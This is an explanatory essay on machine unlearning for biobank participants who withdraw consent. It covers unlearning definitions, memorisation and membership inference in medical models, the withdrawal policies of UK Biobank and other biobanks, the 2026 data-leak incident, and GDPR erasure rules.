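# Verifying that a model has forgotten data after consent is withdrawn

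## What would it mean for a trained model to forget one person?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Organisations want this for several reasons, including copyright disputes and safety rules. The simplest is that a person agreed to let others use their data and later changed their mind. Deleting that person's entry from a database is routine, but it is much harder to remove the entry's effect on a model already trained on it, or to prove to anyone else that this has been done.

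Suppose a biobank, a research collection of blood samples, scans and health records, has 500,000 participants, and research groups have trained models on its data. One participant then withdraws and asks that nothing she gave be used again. Researchers have trained such models on UK Biobank, a British collection of this kind. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* presents Delphi-2M, which was trained on data from 400,000 UK Biobank participants and predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes models trained on tens of thousands of brain scans from the same collection.

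The provider is the organisation that holds the trained model and would have to carry out the removal. The auditor is whoever checks the provider's work, which could be the participant, the biobank, a regulator, or a third party that one of them hires. Before either can do anything useful, they need to agree on what the model should look like after the removal.

### From records to parameters

A model of this kind is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The hospital-record model in Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, has 49.5 million of them, which is small by current standards. Training is the search for good values. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, write it in the usual way, as a search for parameters θ that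 make an average small:

(1/N) · Σ L(yᵢ, θ(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the model's input from record i (a scan, say), yᵢ is the correct answer, θ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The sum runs over all N records, so every participant in the biobank contributes to it.

Nobody can solve this directly for a neural network. Instead, the computer starts from random parameters, takes a small batch of records, slightly changes each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, and repeats this with the next batch. Stibbe and colleagues ran 734,000 such steps with 128 sequences in each. Training leaves the provider with a file of parameters, which can make predictions from new inputs without the training records.

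When a biobank deletes a participant's entry, a model already trained on it does not change and makes the same predictions as before. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, therefore distinguishes deleting stored records from erasing their influence on the model.

### Five blood pressures

A model with a single parameter is enough to show what the second job involves. Five participants have blood pressures of 120, 130, 125, 135 and 190. The model is their mean, 700 / 5 = 140, and it serves as the prediction for the next person who walks in. (This is training in the full sense. The mean is the number that makes the average squared error smallest.)

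Suppose a model's only parameter is the average of five people's readings, 700 / 5 = 140, and the fifth person, whose reading is 190, withdraws. Deleting the 190 from the spreadsheet leaves the parameter at 140, which is higher than any of the four remaining readings, so it still reflects the deleted one. A provider who has kept the sum and the count can correct the parameter without consulting the other four readings, by computing (700 − 190) / (5 − 1) = 127.5. Retraining from scratch without the fifth person would give exactly the same result. Xue and colleagues describe a method by Cao and others that extends this approach to any learning algorithm that can be rewritten in terms of a few sums. The provider subtracts the deleted record's share from each sum and recomputes the model.

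A neural network has no such sums, because it learns in sequence. Suppose the blood-pressure model learned that way too, starting from a guess of 100 and moving halfway towards each reading. The first reading, 190, moves the parameter up by 45, to 145. The second, 120, moves it down by 12.5, to 132.5. Subtracting the 45 that the first person's reading added gives 87.5, but training without that person would have given 110. The subtraction fails because the first reading also changed the effect of the second, which would otherwise have raised the parameter by 10 instead of lowering it by 12.5.

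In this small example, we can still calculate the right correction. Half of the 45 remains after the second step, so we subtract 22.5 from 132.5 and get 110. A neural network takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and each one changes millions of parameters by amounts that depend in a complicated way on all the earlier steps. Nobody has a formula for how the later steps would have gone without the removed data, so they have to be run again. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) states that the only known way to remove data exactly from models like these is to retrain the model, or at least the parts that the data affected.

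### What a model keeps of one person

One record among 500,000 usually has little effect on a trained model, but some records have a strong effect, which is called memorisation. If every record had little effect, a provider could fairly argue that making the model forget one was a formality.

Under the standard definition, a model memorises a record if having that record in the training data changes the model's predictions on it, even if the model stores no copy. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*. They trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had learned from a given patient's data and about 100 had not. They then tested whether the two groups' predictions differed significantly, though a significant difference can be tiny. On emergency-department data, the predictions differed significantly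 for 93.53% of training records with a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined), 3.61% with a neural network, and 0.77% with logistic regression, a far simpler formula.

Patients also have a reason to care about forgetting that is unrelated to privacy. In the same experiments, Knolle and colleagues tested models on patients' later records, which no model had seen. Most predictions barely changed, but across the datasets some shifted by more than 70 percentage points depending on whether the model had learned from the patient's older records. With electrocardiograms, they could detect an effect more than 25 years later. When patients returned with a condition that their old records did not show, models that had learned from those records missed it more often. The number of extra missed diagnoses in this simulation was modest, and nobody has yet measured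 the effect in a working clinic.

Average results can hide a high privacy risk to a few patients. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) reports membership inference tests on models trained on seven clinical datasets. These tests guess from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. They work because a model usually becomes more confident about a record it has trained on, as Knolle explains in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Across all patients, the test did little better than guessing, but for a small number it was almost always right.

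That number was higher for bigger models. On a set of skin photographs, with each photograph counted as one patient, the share with near-perfect test results rose from none in the smallest network to 1 in 10 in the largest. Unusual patients were at greater risk. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost thirteen times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset. The usual explanation is that a model can predict a common case well from similar cases, whereas its prediction for a rare case depends mostly on that case itself. The five blood pressures show the same effect, since removing the 190 moves the mean by 12.5 and removing the 135 moves it by 1.25.

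Generative models can also reproduce their training data. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained image generators on CT, MRI and X-ray collections and found near-copies of about 37% of the training data among the synthetic images. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 10,000 inpatient records, and the models regenerated 3,192 pieces of protected health information.

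Those training sets were small, though. Dar and colleagues used between 242 and 10,000 images per collection, and found less copying with more data. Stibbe and colleagues worked at a scale nearer to a biobank's, with 228,508 patients. To test for memorisation, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's history. The label has no medical meaning, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for patients outside it. A second model, which they overtrained on just 1,000 patients, scored 1.000 and 0.500. The test can evidently detect strong memorisation, and it showed very little in the large model.

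If one participant leaves a biobank of 500,000, a model trained on it probably retains only a faint trace of her data. There is a small chance that the trace is strong, and a larger chance if her disease or her scans are rare. The 0.549 is an average, and finding out how strong a trace she left takes something like the 200 models that Knolle and colleagues trained. A provider who has not done that work cannot assume that her trace is faint.

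### The model that never saw her

Researchers define forgetting by comparing the model with one trained without the participant's data. Her records, which might include a dozen scans and twenty years of diagnoses, are called the forget set, and everyone else's are the retain set. The retrained model is what the provider would get by training from scratch on the retain set with the same procedure, so her data has no influence on it. Machine unlearning means changing the existing model so that it resembles the retrained one, preferably with a small fraction of the computation that retraining would take.

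The blood pressures had one right answer, 127.5, but a neural network has no single right answer because its starting parameters and the order of its training records are random. Retraining twice on the same retain set gives two different files. Exact unlearning therefore takes "resembles" to mean that the unlearned model has the same probability distribution as the retrained model. For any set S of possible models, unlearning is exactly as likely as retraining to produce a model in S.

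An auditor cannot tell from a single model file whether unlearning was exact, because exactness is a property of the provider's procedure. The unlearned model might differ from a retrained one in every parameter and still be a valid draw from the distribution of models that retraining without the person's data would produce.

Exact unlearning is expensive for large networks, so most methods are approximate: they aim to come close to the retrained model, with or without a proof of how close. The best-known form of proof borrows its shape from differential privacy, a technique that limits during training how much any one record can affect the result. A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

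P[unlearned in S] ≤ e^ε · P[retrained in S] + δ

P[retrained in S] ≤ e^ε · P[unlearned in S] + δ

The factor e^ε limits how many times more likely any outcome can be under one procedure than under the other. The δ is an additional allowance, and it must be very small, because a provider who retrained properly 99 times in 100 and did nothing the other time would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning.

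The inequalities are easier to judge as a limit on an auditor's test. Suppose the test flags a model if it finds signs that the participant's data was used to train it, and let S be the set of models it flags. The false positive rate is the chance of flagging a retrained model, P[retrained in S], and the true positive rate is the chance of flagging an unlearned one, P[unlearned in S]. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false positive rate of 1%, the first inequality limits the true positive rate to 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, so the test would miss more than 97 of every 100 unlearned models. Triantafillou and colleagues state the general result and stress that it holds whatever computing power the tester has. It also holds for tests that nobody has invented yet, which trying out existing tests could not establish.

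How much comfort this gives depends heavily on ε:

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate (δ = 0) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

By ε = 5 the guarantee is close to worthless for this purpose. Even at ε = 1, an auditor who accepts more false alarms may achieve a true positive rate above 2.7%. At a false positive rate of 50%, the second inequality caps the true positive rate at about 82%.

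The promise can also vary in scope. Triantafillou and colleagues define it for one dataset and one forget set, which would be enough for this participant's request. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, require the bound to hold for every dataset and every forget set. A provider needs a guarantee of about that strength to make the same promise in advance to all 500,000 participants. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that algorithms with a proved bound exist for convex models (those whose loss has a single valley, like the blood-pressure mean), but for neural networks only under altered training or simplified conditions. For other models and conditions, researchers mostly estimate ε by experiment.

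Alkhatib and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison, partly because models with nearly equal parameters can behave very differently. In their example, the model a · b · x, if a is 1,000, a change of 0.01 in b moves the output at x = 1 by 10. They are right about distances between parameters, and a provider who reported only such a distance would have shown very little. But the objection does not apply to the (ε, δ) definition. S can be any set of models, including "all models that give this participant a diabetes risk above 80%", so the bound covers behaviour as well as parameters.

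### Records, facts and outputs

A request to make a model forget something may concern a record, a fact or an output, and a provider can meet it in one sense but not the others.

The definitions above describe removing a record's influence. This is different from removing a fact whenever other records carry the same fact. Thousands of people in the biobank have smoked and developed lung disease. If one of them leaves, the model will still connect smoking with lung disease, and it should, since the retrained model would have learned the connection from everybody else. Suppression, by contrast, stops information from coming out while the parameters still hold it. The provider does this by adding a filter or training the model to answer "I don't know".

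Yoon and colleagues object that research on language models uses "unlearning" for all of these, and they would reserve the word for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set. They object partly because many benchmarks count a model as having forgotten when it fails to give the reference answer, so a model that refuses every question gets full marks. The retrained model would have answered some of those questions partly or wholly right from general knowledge. If a model does worse on these questions than the retrained model, that is evidence that the provider did something other than remove the data's influence.

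Medical predictions make it especially hard to tell a remembered record from a well-learned fact, because both can produce the same output. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but it should not do so for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and a sore knee just because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training data.

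Stibbe and colleagues gave a model part of the history of patients diagnosed with depression and had it continue each history 20 times. The part they gave left out the diagnosis and was just long enough to single the patient out among the training data. At its best checkpoint, the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for patients it had trained on and 16.8% for patients it had never seen. For patients without a depression diagnosis, the figures were 11.0% and 12.0% respectively. Seeing the model attribute depression to a named person therefore doesn't show whether that person's record was in the training data. Determining that requires a comparison with people outside the data, which is also why the definition of unlearning needs a retrained model.

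Alkhatib and colleagues draw the opposite lesson. They argue that if a model that never trained on someone's data can still reveal private things about them, providers should stop trying to match a model retrained without that data. Providers should instead guarantee a statistical limit on how often the model's outputs reveal something harmful. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but comes with a certificate that it will not reveal something private about them to one that never trained on the data and may still do so.

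Limiting a model's outputs would not carry out the participant's request. She asked for an end to the use of her data, and that data would still shape the model even if the outputs never revealed it. Someone whose only worry is exposure could sensibly prefer such a limit to removal. It could also be a useful addition to removal, since it covers a risk that retraining leaves open.

### What relatives leave behind

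That remaining risk can be large for genetic data. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* points out that a genome, unlike a chest X-ray, is partly shared with relatives, and that family patterns can stay in a model's parameters even after one person's data is perfectly removed. This short legal commentary gives no figures, but simple arithmetic is enough to show the size of the risk.

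Suppose 1 person in 500 carries one copy of a rare variant that raises the risk of some disease. With no other information, the participant's chance of carrying it is 0.2%. Her sister is also in the biobank, has not withdrawn, and carries the variant, which she inherited from one of their parents. Each child of that parent had an even chance of inheriting it, so the participant's chance rises to about 50%. Anyone who can extract the sister's status from the model and knows the two are sisters can make this inference. It doesn't depend on the participant's records, so it would still hold if the provider retrained the model from scratch without them.

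Even without the sister, a model can learn from the other 499,999 people which variants go with which diseases. If a clinic later feeds the participant's genome into the retrained model, the model will estimate her risks about as well as the original would have. The commentary makes the same point about DNA in general: to infer traits, a model needs only the relevant patterns, not access to a person's stored sequence.

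An (ε, δ) bound gives no protection here, however small ε is, because it compares two models that both learned from the sister's data. Differential privacy has a related weakness. Knolle and colleagues warn in their paper on memorisation bias that similarities between relatives can break its assumption that each protected person is independent of the others, which weakens the protection in practice.

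The sister's data stays out of the forget set, because consent currently works person by person and she has not withdrawn hers. Stanford Law School asks whose right should prevail when one sibling consents and the other requests deletion. It suggests that the law may have to consider families as well as individuals, but does not settle the question. The provider can offer to make the model what it would have been if the participant had never joined, and should tell her that such a model may still predict a good deal about her.

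## What does withdrawing consent mean in medical research?

The right to withdraw from medical research is older than biobanks. It was first written for experiments on living people, who need to be able to stop them. Biobanks do research on stored samples and files, often years after participants gave them, so they have had to work out what a participant can stop by withdrawing.

### From stopping an experiment to stopping a use

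*The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) traces the right to withdraw back to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors for coerced experiments. Under the Code, a subject may end an experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible. This right is too narrow to cover someone who feels well but has changed their mind.

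The World Medical Association dropped that condition in its Declaration of Helsinki, under which a subject may withdraw "at any time without reprisal". Protection from reprisal matters because many research subjects are also patients, and may fear that leaving a study will worsen their care. In 2002 the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) went further and gave subjects a right to refuse storage of their material and to have it destroyed. A year later, UNESCO's declaration on human genetic data called for institutions to follow a person's wishes about their data and samples after withdrawal.

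Melham and colleagues suggest that the right to withdraw may have been strongest at this point. In 2009 CIOMS published guidelines for epidemiology, the study of disease across populations, and considered consent in biobanks for the first time. Under these guidelines, researchers must stop collecting new data about anyone who withdraws. They may keep the samples and data they already hold if they said clearly at the outset that they would.

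The retreat had practical causes. A patient can end an experiment on her by refusing the next injection. A biobank participant gives blood and answers questions, and researchers can analyse the results years later without physically affecting her. Melham and colleagues say she has consented to a system of governance, in which the biobank and its committees decide who may use her data and for what, rather than to any particular study. By the time she leaves, researchers may have copied her data, merged it with other people's and published averages that include it and can't be recalled. Melham and colleagues conclude that withdrawal from a biobank has to mean forbidding future uses of material the biobank already has.

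### What each level stops

UK Biobank lets participants leave without giving a reason, and offers them three levels of withdrawal:

| Level | Contact with the participant | New information from her health records | Research on what she already gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| No further access | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| No further use | Stops | Stops | Stops, and UK Biobank destroys her information and samples |

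At the first level, the participant stops receiving letters, but researchers can still get new information from her health records, such as a diabetes diagnosis ten years later. At the second level, nothing is added to her record after the day she withdraws, but researchers can keep using what it already contains. A participant who wants nothing she gave to be used again needs the third level.

Few people have chosen full withdrawal. In a report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June, its Oversight Committee counts about 2,000 cases since recruitment began, out of roughly 500,000 participants. About 10,000 have asked for no further contact.

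Even the third level has three exceptions in the biobank's 2007 governance framework, which Melham and colleagues summarise. Staff may be unable to trace every remnant of a sample they have sent out, they keep some information for audit, and they cannot remove her from completed analyses. UK Biobank now describes "no further use" to participants in stronger terms, saying it "will destroy all information and samples you provided previously".

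Biobanks differ in the levels of withdrawal they offer, though LifeGene, in Sweden, has the same three as UK Biobank. LifeGene asks participants to confirm their choice in writing. It keeps a small administrative record of each person who leaves, separate from the main research database, so that staff don't write to them again by mistake. The record also lets LifeGene study why people leave and whether their departure distorts its findings.

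Our Future Health, another British programme, offers two levels of withdrawal, according to its *How can I leave the programme?* Partial withdrawal ends contact and the collection of new health records, which matches UK Biobank's "no further access". People who only want the messages to stop can change their contact preferences instead. With full withdrawal, the programme also destroys the person's data and samples, except for data it must keep for auditing, archiving and troubleshooting. Full withdrawal does not affect research that has already started, or datasets that the programme prepared for release before the person left.

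Participants in CARTaGENE, a Canadian biobank, can only withdraw completely. Researchers can then no longer get the participant's data and samples from the biobank, but completed and current studies keep any they have already used. HUNT, in Norway, deletes its own copy of the participant's data and destroys the biological material, but projects already under way keep their de-identified copies.

Completed and current studies raise different problems, though biobanks often mention them together. Nobody can undo a completed study, but a research group halfway through an analysis could usually delete a participant's row from its file and run the analysis again. HUNT says it does not require this because collaborators need a guarantee that they can finish their projects. Another biobank could choose a different policy. A trained model fits neither case neatly because it is finished but still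 in use.

### Why American trials keep the data

In drug trials, regulators worry more about losing data. The US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines may go on sale, has a longstanding policy that data collected before someone leaves a trial stays in the study (FDA guidance, 2008).

The patients with the strongest reasons to leave a trial are often the ones whose data matters most to its results, so removing their data can make a drug look safer than it is. Suppose 100 patients take a new drug and it makes 20 of them seriously ill. If 15 of those 20 left because of their illness and their data was removed, the remaining records would show 5 serious illnesses among 85 patients, or about 6%, instead of the true 20%.

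The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) has a looser rule for research that its parent department, the US Department of Health and Human Services, conducts or supports. Under its 2010 guidance, when a subject withdraws completely, investigators must stop interacting with her and stop obtaining new private information about her. They may keep and analyse the data they already have, even if it identifies her, provided that the analysis is within the plan that an ethics board approved. If the FDA does not regulate the study, they may instead agree to destroy her data or leave it out, in consultation with the funding agency.

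American researchers can also offer something like levels of withdrawal. In OHRP's example, a lung cancer patient stops an experimental chemotherapy after two of six monthly cycles because of the side effects. The investigator may ask whether she would still come for the follow-up scans and examinations, so that researchers can learn what happened to her. Even after a complete withdrawal, the study team may check public records to see whether a participant is still alive, according to *Subject Withdrawal from Research*, a plain-language guide from the National Institutes of Health.

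So in an American study that the FDA does not regulate, the investigators could refuse the biobank participant's request for destruction, and in an FDA-regulated trial they would have to.

The trial argument applies only weakly to a biobank at present rates of withdrawal. Suppose 25,000 of 500,000 participants, or 5%, have a disease. If all 2,000 people who have fully withdrawn had that disease, which is very unlikely, the measured rate would fall to 23,000 out of 498,000, or 4.6%. The distortion could be much greater for a rare disease, and a large wave of withdrawals would change this calculation. But a biobank that has lost 0.4% of its participants can't plausibly argue that its science depends on refusing withdrawals.

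### Removing a participant from researchers' projects

Most of UK Biobank's researchers now work on its Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service where they can analyse data without downloading it. The American company DNAnexus runs the platform. In October 2025 it began offering researchers a voluntary way to remove withdrawn participants from their projects, and since 1 April 2026 the rules have allowed the company to force the removal. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* describes the procedure.

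Researchers get an email at least two weeks before the removal and can see the days remaining on the project's settings page. Those who don't want to wait can queue for an earlier removal. On the day, the platform removes the project's database and its access to files that cover the whole study population and include the withdrawn person, such as the participant lists that accompany genetic data. To get them back, the researcher opens the withdrawal details and clicks a button to complete the updates. The whole process should take a day or two.

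This is much stronger than sending researchers a list of names to delete, because UK Biobank controls the place where the files are stored, so researchers lose the files even if they ignore every email. But it covers only those files and the database. The procedure does not list tables or models that a researcher has already made from them.

UK Biobank closed the whole platform only three weeks after enforcement became possible. It planned to reopen in phases from September, but in late October it was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. By then, an independent security company had passed the platform, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the incident that led to the closure.

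### The copies that had already left

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or seemed related to it. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer individual records without names or addresses, and one of these advertised data on all 500,000 participants.

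UK Biobank traced the data to research projects at Chinese hospitals by comparing samples and screenshots with its own systems. One hospital reported that a postgraduate had borrowed a colleague's login, and another reported that a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The platform already blocked direct downloads of participants' records, but researchers could export their results, and nobody checked the files first. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the records and exported them this way. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. Its Oversight Committee warns that much of this account comes from the institutions involved and that UK Biobank has had little opportunity to verify it.

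For someone who wants to withdraw, the older copies matter more than the three listings. From 2012 until mid-2024, UK Biobank routinely let approved researchers download de-identified data to their own computers, and more than 4,000 projects did so. Whole genome sequences never left the platform. Each institution signed a contract that required it to delete the data when the project ended. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted the data. In April 2026, about 1,200 other projects still held downloads legitimately, and the last of these must delete them by April 2027.

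Some of the 700 may have wiped their disks without filling in the form, so a missing confirmation does not prove that the data still exists. Confirmations rest only on the institutions' word, so the Committee wants UK Biobank to audit some of them, as the contract allows. Some researchers have also accidentally published participants' data along with their analysis code on sites such as GitHub, where anyone could have copied it without UK Biobank knowing.

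UK Biobank's one good way to press researchers to delete data is to withhold access. In *UKB-RAP*, its notice about the reopening, it promises access only to researchers and institutions that have met their obligations, including those on data deletion. This gives a group that wants to continue its research a strong reason to comply, but a group that finished years ago has little to lose by ignoring the request.

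Suppose the participant chooses "no further use" once the platform is running again. Within weeks, UK Biobank could remove her from every project there and show her a log of the removal. It could not do the same for a file that a university downloaded in 2019. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from the incident that biobanks have relied too heavily on vetting researchers before they get access, and should keep supervising what happens to the data afterwards. A promise to honour withdrawal depends on that supervision more than most promises do, because withdrawal always comes after someone has had access.

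### How many people left

UK Biobank then emailed about 313,000 participants and wrote to another 112,000 to tell them what had happened. By 22 May it had received 276 requests to withdraw. Of these, 158 people had confirmed, 9 had changed their minds after talking to staff, and 109 had yet to decide. Those who confirmed were about 1 in every 2,700 people contacted, and most of them chose "no further use". Withdrawals after earlier press coverage were similarly few, with 31 confirmed after stories about insurance companies using the data and 166 after stories about researchers in China.

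This count may understate how many people wanted to leave. It stops about two weeks after the last letters went out, and some unhappy participants may not have known they could withdraw or may not have got round to it. But even if all 109 undecided participants later withdrew, the total would be below 1 in 1,500.

One explanation is that participants do not see consent as their means of control. *The research relationship* (2025), a study of how biobank participants think about consent, found that they hold the biobank responsible for decisions about research and see their consent as the start of a relationship that continues through communication. Participants' reaction in the spring of 2026 fits this quite well. The Committee found that they were most dissatisfied with the timing of the news, because many heard about the listings from the media before they heard from UK Biobank.

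### How strong should the right be?

Ethicists often describe the right to withdraw in absolute terms. Melham and colleagues quote Holm's 2011 article on withdrawal from research biobanks: the right is "unconditional and requires no explanation or justification". Under this description, participants may leave at any time without giving a reason. Most of the disagreement is about how much of their data must be withdrawn when they leave, which the description doesn't specify.

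Helgesson and Johnsson (2005), in *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples*, asked whether the right to withdraw should apply to stored samples. They found no explicit argument for it in the guidelines they studied, which suggests that guideline writers had carried the right over from experiments on people without asking whether the reasons for it still applied. Helgesson and Johnsson thought that enough of them did. They considered the arguments against the right inconclusive and based their case for it on autonomy, privacy, personal integrity and trust in medical research. They also concluded that participants should be able to waive the right in certain cases.

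The case for limiting the right to withdraw is that using a participant's data does not physically harm her, so she has less need to be able to stop immediately, and that tracing every copy of her data may be impossible. Melham and colleagues accept a right that covers only new research, but would offer participants more choice in return. They want participants to be able to leave some kinds of research and stay in others, or take a break and come back later, perhaps by changing their settings on a website. At the biobanks Melham and colleagues reviewed, withdrawal was final.

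The difficulty of tracing copies is a weak reason to deny her the right to withdraw, however. Even if UK Biobank cannot find one university's copy, it can still remove her data from the platform. The Xianyu listings also make it harder to argue that research on stored data carries no risk serious enough to justify withdrawing. Because copies are hard to trace, UK Biobank should be candid with participants about how far a withdrawal will reach.

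Kaaya's *Right to withdraw consent from biobank research: A weak right wrapped in empty promises?* (2025) finds this candour missing. The article examines what withdrawal amounts to in Europe, where data-protection law sometimes lets a biobank keep using data after consent is withdrawn. Kaaya's doctoral thesis, *The Ethics of Informed Consent in Open Science* (2025), which includes the article, explains the method. Kaaya compared what the consent documents of one Finnish and one German biobank said about withdrawal with the applicable laws and policies. Kaaya then considered what a reader with no legal training would take the statements to mean, and what that reader would infer from what was left unsaid.

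Both documents made promises that neither law nor practice supported. The German one implied that the biobank would delete or anonymise all of a person's data. The Finnish one confused withdrawing consent with a separate legal right to object, and promised to remove all health-related data. Kaaya presents the two documents as illustrations and does not claim that they represent all biobanks.

UK Biobank may not pass the same test. It says it will destroy all the information a participant provided, so that researchers can no longer use it. A participant who reads this would probably conclude that no researcher will have her data afterwards. UK Biobank can't assure her of that, because about 700 institutions have yet to confirm deletion.

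Kaaya's thesis defends a theory from the philosophers Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, on which consent justifies research only if the procedure for obtaining it was fair. A misleading form makes the procedure unfair to everyone who signs, whether or not it fooled them. Kaaya therefore also doubts the remedy that Melham and colleagues favour, a website full of settings. If the law and the biobank's own rules limit what a participant can control, the website may only make her feel more in control, and a plain statement of the limits would be more honest. The two positions are compatible as long as each setting works as labelled, as UK Biobank's first two levels seem to.

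The right to withdraw is harder to uphold in stem cell research. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) concerns pluripotent stem cell lines, which are cultures of cells that can develop into many kinds of tissue. Laboratories can grow a line indefinitely, send it around the world and turn it into many products. *Withdrawal from Biobank Research* (2012) had already identified five areas that needed more attention before anyone could decide whether donors of such cells should be able to withdraw, and under what circumstances.

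Copies of a dataset spread in much the same way, but removing one donor does far less damage. A biobank that deletes one participant still has 499,999 others. A cell line usually comes from a single donor, so honouring her withdrawal in full means destroying the line and everything laboratories have grown from it. If there is a good case for letting people waive in advance the right to withdraw, as Helgesson and Johnsson propose, it is probably for cell lines. A trained model, like a dataset, would lose little without any one person's data, but removing that data is hard, as it is with a cell line.

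## Does a withdrawal reach models that were already trained?

Data-protection law and the contracts and policies that a biobank imposes on researchers determine what happens when a participant withdraws. These rules were written mostly with stored records in mind, so it is not immediately clear how they apply to a trained model.

### What the GDPR gives someone who withdraws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, and Britain kept a very similar version after leaving the EU. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An organisation that decides why and how to use such data is called a controller, and it needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use the data.

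Suppose researchers trained a model on the participant's data in 2024, with her consent as the legal basis, and she withdraws in 2026. Article 7(3) lets her withdraw at any time, but the 2024 training stays lawful, so she can't argue that the model should never have existed. Under Article 17(1)(b), she can have her personal data erased if the controller has no other legal ground for using it. This right clearly covers her scans and diagnoses in the researchers' files, but it covers the model only if the model itself contains personal data about her.

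Under the research exception in Article 17(3)(d) of the GDPR, a controller with proper safeguards may refuse erasure if it would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. A large biobank would struggle to show this for stored data, since it loses very little by deleting one record. The provider of a trained model has a better case if it can remove one person's data only by deleting the model or paying for a long retraining. That case would weaken if someone developed a cheap and reliable method of unlearning.

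### When consent is not the legal basis

Much of this does not apply to UK Biobank's participants, because UK Biobank does not use consent as its legal basis. According to its *Access Procedures* (2022), UK Biobank relies on legitimate interests, which let an organisation use personal data without consent unless people's interests and rights outweigh its reasons for using the data. For health and genetic data, which need extra justification, UK Biobank also relies on a provision for research.

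In a 2019 brief for GA4GH, an international alliance that develops standards for sharing genomic data, Michael Beauvais explains that a controller relying only on consent must stop processing and delete the data when someone withdraws. Because this could seriously disrupt research, he suggests considering other legal bases. Researchers may still need a participant's consent for ethical reasons, but that consent is then separate from their legal basis for using her data. If she withdraws it, they may be able to keep using the data they already have under the GDPR, provided they told her clearly that this would happen.

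UK Biobank goes further, saying that its choice of legal basis does not affect a participant's ability to withdraw for any reason at any time. When it stops researchers from using a withdrawn participant's data, it is mainly keeping a promise it made at recruitment, not complying with Article 17(1)(b). How far that promise extends to trained models depends mainly on what UK Biobank told participants.

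Article 21 also gives her a right to object whenever a controller relies on legitimate interests. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing, and a successful objection entitles her to erasure. But she has to give reasons that relate to her particular situation, which she doesn't have to do when she leaves UK Biobank.

A participant who objects to a model would have to send her objection to the model's provider, which is responsible for it because UK Biobank treats each research institution as a separate controller. The provider knows her only by a code specific to its project and can't trace that code back to her. UK Biobank can, so the provider would need its help to find her record if it wanted to honour her objection.

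### Is the model personal data?

Regulators have disagreed about whether a model can contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. On this view, people can demand the correction or erasure of a system's output, but not of the model inside it.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a different position in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The Irish regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB said it doesn't, because personal information may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a form that looks nothing like the original records, and someone may be able to extract it.

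Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the chances of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators have to consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given cost, time and available technology. They may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a hospital's staff can use.

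Both chances must be insignificant "for any data subject", which is a hard standard for medical models to meet. Knolle and colleagues found that a membership inference test can do little better than guessing across all patients and still be almost always right about a few, so a provider who reports only the average has not shown that the model is anonymous. A successful test reveals only that someone's record was in the training data, not their diagnosis, but that fact is much more sensitive if the data came from a cancer clinic than from a general biobank. The EDPB includes membership inference among the attacks that controllers should test for, but does not say that a successful attack is enough to make a model personal data.

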